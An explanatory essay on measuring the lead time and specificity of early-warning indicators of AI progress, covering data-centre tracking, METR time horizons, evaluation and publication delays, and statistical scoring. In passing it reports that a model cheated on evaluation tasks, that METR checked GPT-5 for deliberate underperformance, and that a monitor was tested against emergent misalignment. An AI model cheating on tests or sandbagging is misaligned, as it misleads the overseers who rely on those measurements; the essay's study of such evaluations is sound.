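# Lead time and specificity in early-warning indicators of AI progress

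## Background: three kinds of advance notice about AI

An early-warning indicator of AI progress is something people can observe now that gives them reason to expect a particular capability or danger later. Some indicators come very early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched a public database of large data centres compiled from satellite images and building permits, gave January 2028 as the expected opening date for the first phase of Meta's Hyperion site. Anyone with access to the images could therefore watch the site being built more than two years before it was expected to train any models. A safety test on a finished model comes much later. Suppose a company plans to release a model next month and asks outside testers whether it can break into a corporate network unaided. If it can, the testers know far more precisely what is coming than anyone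 could from a photograph of a building site, but they have only a month's notice.

The target event is the development that people want warning of. It must be defined clearly enough that people can tell afterwards whether and when it happened. One example is the first public release of a model past a stated level of hacking skill; "AI gets dangerous" is too vague. An indicator is any observable quantity or event used to judge whether the target event is coming, such as a count of chips or a test score. Lead time is the time from the indicator's alarm to the target event. Specificity is how narrowly the signal identifies which capability is coming, how strong it will be, and when it will arrive. Hyperion offers a long lead time but very little specificity, while the failed hacking test offers a short lead time and high specificity. Much of the practical argument about warning in AI is over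 whether there is always a trade-off between the two.

### From building site to release

A company needs chips and somewhere to put them before it can start work on a large AI model. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Companies use these sites to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. The sites are hard to hide, and analysts following Epoch AI's *Methodology* look first for cleared land, then for roofs, and then for the equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse (rows of backup generators, a substation and large cooling units with fans on top). They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can shed, then how much power its computers can draw, and then how many chips of the likely type are inside. They state the result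 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed.

The underlying unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second at the low precision that Epoch AI assumes. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. Estimating it from a data centre's capacity takes some guessing. The leading data centres of mid-2024 held about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If one of them had trained a single model for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed (both figures are illustrative), it would have performed roughly 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Outsiders may also have to guess who is using a data centre, since Epoch AI sometimes cannot establish which company uses a site or how much of the site it uses.

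The first and usually the longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of log 8, about 2.08, and a better predictor would have a lower one. Developers watch this number throughout a run and seldom publish it for their best models. It describes skill at predicting text in general, and it is a long way from there to whether the model can find a flaw in a web browser.

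Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high grades more likely. A language model trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering is called a reasoning model. The method suits code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is hard to track from outside the company because it can change what a model is able to do without any new buildings appearing in satellite images, and the scores from the training run stay within the company.

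Developers test models throughout development, and most heavily towards the end. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near the top, which is one reason Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A pre-release evaluation tests a model for a capability of concern before its public release. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, carried out one on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes it as an assessment of how far GPT-5, or models of the near future, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR measured the model's capabilities, used automated review of its reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance, and had OpenAI answer a checklist meant to show whether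 the measurements could be misleading.

Evaluations of this sort matter because many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on their models' measured capabilities. A capability threshold is the level at which such a commitment takes effect. For example, a commitment may say that the developer must add protections before releasing a model that reaches the threshold.

After a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests. The results come too late to warn anyone about that model, but each one adds a point to a trend that may give notice of later models. Most people use METR's time horizon this way.

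### How METR computes a time horizon

A score of 60% on one benchmark has no obvious relation to a score of 60% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a common unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The measurement begins with a collection of tasks, originally 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. It takes 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. One of the longest tasks, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies,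 takes eight hours.

METR then times people on the tasks. For the longer ones, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged January 2026 collection. The share is much higher among the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. METR (2026) had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more.

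The model now attempts every task several times, with software around it that lets it run commands and see the results. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

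Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model so that the curve matches its successes and failures as closely as possible. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less, so that a dozen versions of one puzzle do not dominate the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the curve is at exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *q* as *h*(1/*q* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

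For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study by this measure, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. That ratio of roughly four implies a *β* close to 1, which makes the odds of success about *h* divided by *t*. On a four-hour task, the odds would be about one to four, or a 20% chance. The model is therefore dependable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

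A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The person used for comparison is new to the work, closer to a freelance contractor than to an employee who knows the project.

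METR's method has weaknesses. It treats human times as exact and leaves out people who tried a task and failed, as ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The logarithm in the formula also builds in the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. They also contrast the measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can draw on many more benchmarks because it doesn't need human times, but whose units therefore have no meaning outside the index.

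METR also regards measurements above 16 hours on the 228-task collection as unreliable, because so few tasks are long enough to separate one strong model from another. In November 2026 it published an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

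To turn horizons into a forecast, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line, which showed horizons doubling about every seven months. A forecaster can then extend the line to estimate when models will reach a given horizon. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that pace, and the paper's own range for reaching a month was late 2028 to early 2031. In practice, people often forecast less far ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra settled on 24 to allow for a recent speed-up, but by March felt that this was much too conservative.

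### A ranking to test, and the people who would use it

These stages suggest a ranking in which compute gives years of notice, extrapolated time horizons give about a year or somewhat more, and evaluations give months. Each part of it has some support. Epoch AI lists a planned data centre only once construction has started, but its database still covers the next two to three years. Extrapolating a trend requires no data centre under construction and no finished model, only the assumption that the next year will resemble the last few. An evaluation requires the model itself, or an early version of it, and running METR's time-horizon tests alone takes at least one to two weeks.

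The ranking is still a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt each level. Knowing two years ahead that a data centre will open gives two years' notice of a capability only if somebody can say what the data centre will make possible. A trend line can be extended five years as easily as one, so "about a year" is a judgement about how far to trust it. An evaluation may give more than a few months' notice if its results also bear on later models, as METR intended with its evaluation of GPT-5.

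How much notice is enough depends on who has to act. A developer can postpone a release in an afternoon if its leadership is willing, but new safeguards take weeks or months to build and test, and protecting a model against theft by a capable state can take longer. Governments are slower because even an agency with the legal power to act has to find money and hire people who understand the tests, and a new law often takes years.

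Advance notice also matters to defenders, who neither build the models nor regulate them. The volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of software can often repair a known flaw within days. Searching the whole code for unreported flaws is a much bigger job, and every hospital and power company running the software then has to install the repairs. A month's warning of a model that is good at finding such flaws might give defenders time to fix the worst bugs in the most important programs, provided that the people who tested the model share what they found.

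## What counts as lead time

Lead time is the date of the target event minus the date of the alarm:

$$L = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Lead time is the gap between two dates, and people can choose both in several ways, often without saying which they chose. Epidemiologists ran into this problem when they began testing sewage for the coronavirus. *Wastewater pandemic preparedness* reports estimates that the virus appeared in wastewater anywhere from 2 to 14 days before it appeared in case counts. It also cites a complaint by Olesen and colleagues that researchers used "lead time" for different things, such as first finding a disease in a town and spotting a sudden rise in infections. The lead also depends on which later event is used for comparison. According to *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond*, the lead from sewage is generally shortest over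 positive tests, longer over hospital admissions and longest over deaths. The lead over positive tests shrank when health services began reporting results faster, even though the sewage signal came no later than before.

### Choosing the two dates

An AI model has a similar series of dates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development) and a much stronger version that Anthropic released in April to participants in its Project Glasswing. METR tested the early version in March 2026 and listed the result on 8 May. An alarm on 1 January would have come two to three months before METR's test, at least three months before the April release, and more than four months before METR's result was public. The checkpoint existed before any of those dates, and the first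 harm done with a model that strong could come after all of them.

Lead time should be measured to the event that the response has to precede. Protection against theft has to be in place when the model first exists inside the company, while people repairing software usually have until outsiders can use the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that measures against dangerous capabilities should respond mainly to demonstrated capability and not wait for widespread deployment. It adds that practical barriers to exploiting a capability affect whether attackers gain from it.

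The criterion for the event should also not depend on later data. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when small language models would learn a particular skill during training. Howe first dated the skill to the point where a model reached half of its own highest score. A single unusually high score late in training was enough to make that definition unreliable, so Howe replaced it with a fixed score.

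The alarm date also depends on the threshold. An alarm set at a two-hour time horizon goes off one doubling earlier than one set at four hours, but usually with more false alarms. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a lower "alert threshold" that shows when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

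Flood engineers make the same choice when they decide how long to watch the rain before warning a town. Waiting longer makes the forecast more accurate but leaves less time to act. *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, suggests watching for about 15 to 25% of the time water takes to run from the far edge of the catchment to its outlet.

### Why a long forecast can be a short warning

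Forecast distance is how far a forecast reaches beyond the last data point. It is easy to confuse with lead time because both measure time into the future. A forecast made in 2026 that a capability will arrive in 2036 has a distance of ten years. If the capability arrives in spring 2027, the forecast has given no usable warning, and may have done harm by persuading people they could wait.

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 was a milder case. It predicted that models' time horizons would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. At a steady growth rate, they would have passed 12 hours around the middle of the year. On 20 February, METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Taken at face value, though, it means that a forecast reaching almost a year ahead gave about five weeks'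 notice of the 12-hour mark, when a reader would have expected nearly six months.

### From lead time to usable lead time

Some of the lead time is gone before anyone can use it. Somebody has to take the measurement, the result has to reach the people who would act on it, and they have to make up their minds. Usable lead time is what remains:

$$U = L - d_{\text{measurement}} - d_{\text{publication}} - d_{\text{decision}}.$$

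A response that takes time *R* can finish before the event only if *U* is at least *R*. The Corps uses a similar formula for floods, where actual warning time is the maximum potential warning time minus the time spent recognising the threat. Another Corps paper, *TP 131*, counts the maximum from the first sign of rain. Lead time for an AI indicator should likewise be counted from when the thing it measures passes the threshold, even if nobody has looked yet. Counting from publication and then subtracting the publication delay would count that delay twice.

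By METR's own account, one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first arrange access to the model, which for an unreleased one includes setting up access controls and sorting out unfamiliar behaviour in the interface. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that will run it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they run every task in the main collection six times. Those thousand or so runs should take about a day, but in practice the equipment breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart. Automatic searches and staff also flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them before settling the scores.

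Publication can take longer. METR publishes a figure once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. The early Mythos Preview was listed in May, between five and ten weeks after the tests in March. METR doesn't measure every model. At one point it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure, so anyone relying on the public list for a warning about them couldn't have known when, or whether, one would come.

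Suppose a model passes an alarm threshold three months, or 13 weeks, before the target event. Measurement takes two weeks. Publication takes another four or eight weeks, which roughly matches the range for Mythos Preview. The people who must act need three weeks to decide, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Weeks | Developer, told directly | Public, faster publication | Public, slower publication |
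|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Measurement | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Publication | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Decision | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Usable lead time** | **8** | **4** | **0** |

Only someone who heard the result privately would have time for a six-week programme of software repairs. Four weeks would still be enough to postpone a release.

Public reports may also leave out some of the content. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government that wants to see the evidence before it acts may need extra weeks to obtain it, which lengthens the decision term in the formula.

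### Lead times vary, and some never finish

An indicator's lead time varies even under laboratory conditions. Howe trained 30 small models with the same design, varying only the random seed. The target event was induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it and copying what came next. The alarm was triggered when a simpler component, which attends to the preceding token, grew past a set strength. The alarm came a median of 975 training steps before induction, with a range of 825 to 1,125.

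Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss. It was just as good at predicting which models would acquire the skill sooner, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps too late. A strong correlation between an indicator and an event therefore doesn't guarantee any notice, and Howe reports the correlation and the lead time together.

Outside the laboratory the spread is wider. The Corps warns in its letter that when potential warning times vary a lot, many floods may allow much less warning than the average. The delays also vary. *Wastewater Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 at Long-Term Care Facilities* found that midweek samples took a median of 26 to 37 hours to return results, depending on the day. Friday samples took 74 hours because the laboratory staff didn't work weekends.

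The average usable lead time is a poor guide for planning. If five past episodes had usable lead times of 2, 3, 4, 20 and 21 weeks, the average would be ten weeks, but a six-week response would have been too late in three of the five. A planner needs to know how often the usable lead time was at least as long as the response.

That calculation has to include the failures. An event with no alarm is a miss. Howe gives an alarm after the event a lead of zero, which is sensible because nobody can prepare for something that has already happened. Leaving such cases out can make an indicator look excellent. One that gave a year's notice of two events and no notice of eight others has a median lead of a year if only its successes are counted.

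An alarm whose event has not yet come is harder to score. Statisticians call such a case censored: if the alarm went off 14 months ago, its lead time is at least 14 months, but nobody knows the final figure. Dropping these cases biases the result downwards, because long leads take the longest to complete. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, keeps them in for as long as they carry information. It estimates the chance that a lead time is longer than *t* as

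$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{e_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the number of events that came exactly *t<sub>i</sub>* after their alarms, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of alarms that people had followed for at least that long without an earlier event.

In a hypothetical set of four alarms, two were followed by events, after four and six months, and two are still open, at five and 14 months. One of the four alarms ends at four months, so the estimated chance that the lead exceeds four months is ¾. At six months only two alarms remain under observation and one of them ends, so the estimated chance that the lead exceeds six months is ¾ × ½, or 37.5%. Someone who looked only at the two completed cases would conclude that the lead never exceeds six months.

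The method assumes that open alarms will eventually be followed by an event. Howe could check this by building models that were incapable of learning induction, and so could distinguish runs that needed more training from runs with a false alarm. Analysts can't do this for AI progress in the real world, so they should state how long an alarm may stay open before it counts as false.

### Two cases that strain the definition

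Many capabilities improve gradually and have no natural date of arrival. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale like the one for temperature, where each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. An analyst can still define an event by choosing a threshold, such as the first public model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, but measurements may not show when a model crossed it. METR estimated that the early Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). METR considered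 none of these figures robust.

Milestone dates can also change after they are first estimated. METR revised its estimates for many older models when it released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over eight months at the original seven-month pace. If a data centre seemed to open five months before the 16-hour mark, an error of that size could mean it opened after the mark.

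Errors in the horizon estimates affect lead time less when the alarm and the event are on the same scale. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the dates of the two-hour alarm and the 16-hour event shift by the same amount, so the time between them doesn't change. That time depends only on the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might also change the doubling time.

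The other difficult case is a warning that prevents the harm. Suppose a test shows that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer adds safeguards, and no attack follows. If the target event was an attack, the warning looks the same in the record as a false alarm. Flood engineers don't have this problem because evacuating a town doesn't stop the river from rising.

When the response to a warning prevents the predicted event, it often helps to measure lead time to an event that the response doesn't affect. If safeguards prevented an attack, for example, the model still had the skill to carry it out, so an analyst can measure to the date when it acquired that skill. This doesn't work if the developer responded by stopping the training run. The lead time then depends on when the model would have acquired the skill, and the best evidence may be a similar model whose developer continued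 training.

Without such a comparison, the analyst can treat the case as censored on the day the developer intervened. But people tend to intervene when danger looks close, so the censored cases are probably those with the shortest leads. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that cases are censored for reasons unrelated to their lead times, so here it would overestimate the typical lead.

### Faster progress means less notice

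Suppose that an alarm goes off at horizon *h*<sub>alarm</sub> and the event is a model reaching *h*<sub>event</sub>. If horizons double every *T* months, the lead time is

$$L = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{event}}}{h_{\text{alarm}}}\right).$$

Going from two hours to 16 takes three doublings. The alarm gives 21 months' notice if each doubling takes seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, and about 11 months' notice if each takes 3.6 months.

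At the faster pace of AI progress, usable lead time shrinks by more than half, because testers and officials don't work any faster. If measurement, publication and decision take six months together, the usable lead falls from 15 months to just under five. Restoring the full 21 months of lead would require an alarm almost six doublings before the event, at a horizon of about 17 minutes. A model that can do 17-minute tasks gives much weaker grounds for expecting a particular later model.

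Howe's small models showed a similar pattern. Across 80 training runs, the alarm typically came after about 84% of the time the skill took to appear, so it gave fewer steps of notice for models that learned faster. This pattern may not hold for an indicator whose lead time comes from another process. For example, the time needed to finish a building site doesn't depend on how quickly models are improving.

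The same arithmetic applies to a developer that tests at fixed intervals. If it tests every six months and sets its alert threshold one doubling below the critical level, a model just short of the threshold at one test could pass the critical level before the next. With a seven-month doubling time, the next test would come a month before the model reached the critical level. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it would come more than two months after. To prevent this, the developer would have to test at least every three and a half months or lower the alert threshold to about 1.7 doublings below the critical level, and either change would still leave it no time to respond.

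## What specificity means and why it belongs beside lead time

Lowering an alert threshold lengthens the lead time but causes more false alarms. A reader given only the lead time doesn't know how many false alarms came with it, or whether people could tell from the alarm what to prepare for.

### Three faults that people call ambiguity

People call a warning ambiguous when it has any of three quite different faults. A false alarm is an alarm that the target event doesn't follow. A signal with low specificity fits several different events, so it may be right that something is coming and still not show what. Noise is imprecision in the measurement, which leaves people unsure whether the indicator has passed its threshold at all. (Statisticians also have a quantity called specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. It is unrelated to how narrowly a signal points to one event.)

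An early warning in biology in 2025 was probably a false alarm. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), and many people feared that such models would let novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices, who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 77 forecasters and specialists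 surveyed beforehand had a median prediction of 27% for the AI group.

The alarm may have been early rather than false. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The alarm was false if the target event was a large benefit to novices within six months of the benchmark result, but if the window was two years, it is too early to tell.

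Pretraining loss is a good example of low specificity. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with ten training runs per size that differ only in their random starting point. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to continue a repeated string of numbers and others never did. Yet runs of the same size ended with similar training loss, according to the companion essay *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), so someone who knew only the loss could not have told which runs had learned the skill.

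The biology trial's result was also noisy. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other finished the core tasks, so the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. The trial could still rule out the forecasters' 27%, because a true rate that high would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly noisy, with an interval covering more than three and a half doublings, so the true value could have been on either side of a 16-hour alarm threshold.

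Noise, low specificity and false alarms need different remedies. A bigger trial or a larger set of long tasks reduces noise, but it doesn't make an indicator more specific. Measuring pretraining loss to ten decimal places, for example, would not show which skills a model has. Fixing low specificity requires a different indicator, usually one closer to the event. False alarms require a higher threshold or a second signal to check the first.

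### What an alarm does to a probability

Suppose that the chance of a target event in the coming year is 10% before anyone looks at the indicator. The hit rate *h* is the share of years with the event in which the alarm goes off beforehand, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event once the alarm has sounded:

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)},$$

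where *p* is the starting probability. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a thousand imaginary years, of which 100 contain the event. The hit rate is 90% in both columns.

| | False-alarm rate 50% | False-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the 100 years with the event | 90 | 90 |
| Alarms in the 900 years without it | 450 | 45 |
| **Probability of the event after an alarm** | **17%** | **67%** |
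| Probability of the event after silence | 2% | 1% |

Both indicators catch nine events out of ten, and both could have the same lead time. But the event is still unlikely after an alarm from one indicator, while it is twice as likely to happen as not after an alarm from the other. The probability after an alarm is lower when the event is rarer. If the starting probability is 1%, even an alarm from the better indicator raises it only to about 15%.

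The last row matters too, because an indicator with many false alarms can still be good at ruling out an event if it seldom fails to give an alarm before a real one. Developers used biology benchmarks in this way. According to METR, companies could rely on models scoring below experts to help rule out danger. Once models passed the experts on most of these tests, that was no longer possible, and the high scores were much weaker evidence about risk than the low scores had been.

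Bayes' rule also shows why low specificity is a problem. An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by *h*/*f*. If a drop in loss is as likely before a jump in hacking skill as before a jump in chemistry skill, it raises the odds of both by the same factor. It therefore doesn't help a government with money for only one defence programme decide which to fund.

A forecaster can make the false-alarm rate look better by keeping the target event vague. "A new capability will appear within a year" has been a safe prediction for some time, so an alarm for it would rarely be false. "A public model will be able to break into a corporate network unaided within a year" could easily be wrong. A low false-alarm rate is only impressive if the event is narrow enough to prepare for.

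### Lead time at a capped false-alarm rate

An alarm that is always on has unlimited lead time, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so *h*/*f* is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) describes this as one end of a range of thresholds. At the other end, the threshold is so high that the alarm never sounds, so there are no false alarms but also no warnings.

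Between these ends, an analyst can plot lead time against false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. If a missed event counts as zero lead, lowering the threshold can't shorten the lead for any event, because a rising indicator reaches a lower threshold no later than a higher one. Lead time therefore never falls as the false-alarm rate goes up, but how much it rises depends on the indicator. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, Singh (2026) tried to predict when the prices of 350 American stocks would start to accelerate. As Singh allowed more false alerts, the share of episodes caught rose from 11.5% to 24.1% and then to 42.5%, while the typical lead for caught episodes grew only from 5.4 days to 5.9 and then to 6.5. The last setting produced 1.64 false alerts per stock per year, or about 570 a year across all 350.

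Tornado warnings show what can happen when an agency raises its threshold for issuing warnings. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 31 years of American warnings and finds an abrupt change in 2012, when forecasters seem to have put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Among tornadoes warned of in advance, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016. The share of all tornadoes with any advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about half in 2013–2016. The Weather Service also shortened its default warning period in 2012, so a higher threshold may not explain all of the decline. The pattern seems to have lasted. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a summary of a review by an American research organisation, reports that the service had met its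 false-alarm goal in nine of the last 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

Brooks and Correia separate the threshold for issuing warnings from the quality of the warning system. Between 1986 and the mid-2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to two-thirds, while the share of warnings that were false slowly fell. Moving the threshold can't do both, so the system must have improved. The official average lead time obscured the kind of improvement because it counted every tornado without an advance warning as zero. The average rose as forecasters missed fewer tornadoes, even though the warnings they gave came no earlier than before.

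To compare two indicators fairly, an analyst can choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, set each indicator's threshold to stay within it, and then compare their lead times and hit rates. Many researchers don't report enough to allow this. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, a review of attempts to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings, found that studies often left out false alarms or defined them inconsistently. Many of the systems predicted around nine in ten seizures. Where studies did report false-alarm rates, most ranged from 0.039 to 0.73 per hour, or from about one a day to more than 17.

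A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The monitor gave false alarms at 2.0% of the harmless checkpoints. But in the 24 runs where both the alarm and the danger occurred, the median lead time was zero. Four alarms came before the danger, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four after it.

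### A small-scale demonstration

Howe set out to measure lead time at a controlled false-alarm rate, which Howe says earlier work on warning signs in training had never done. Howe's 30 models were transformers, the standard design for language models, with only two layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that control which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. In induction, a head in the first layer passes information from each token to the one after it, and a head in the second layer uses that information to find the passage to copy. The first-layer head, which triggered Howe's alarm, has to form before induction can work.

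The 30 models learned induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* offers a simple equation for when this happens, based on batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and context size (how much text it can look back on). Both values were the same for all the models, so the equation would predict the same step for each. The step at which the first-layer head passed its threshold was a much better predictor, ranking the models in almost exactly the order they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is perfect agreement).

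The loss alarm also scored 0.977 with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, although its median lead was only 50 steps, compared with 975. Howe had planned to judge the alarms by rank correlation alone but concedes that this was a mistake, because an alarm can rank events perfectly by detecting each one as it happens.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on a version of the artificial language without repetition, so nothing in training rewarded the skill. The other five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then settled on the rule that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new models. The prediction was correct for all ten models with a wider design and for nine of the ten trained on a different language.

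Next, Howe tried to make the rule fail. In the original language without repetition, the first-layer head had no use, so it never formed. Howe built a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, and again trained ten models that could not learn induction. The head formed in all ten, causing a false alarm each time. Someone who had tested the alarm only in the first language would have concluded that it never gave false alarms.

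The repaired alarm sounded only if the head had passed its threshold and the model had also begun to predict repeated text better. The second signal alone went off too soon in two of the ten models that later learned induction. Together, the signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked models of either language. In the trap language, they also ranked the ten successful models perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

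Combining signals can make a warning much more specific. Suppose two alarms each have a 90% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Both go off before 81% of events but in only 4% of the periods without one. If the starting probability of an event is 10%, one alarm raises it to 33% and the two together raise it to 69%. Combining them loses some lead time, because the combined warning comes only when the slower alarm goes off. It also doesn't help if both alarms respond to the same irrelevant cause.

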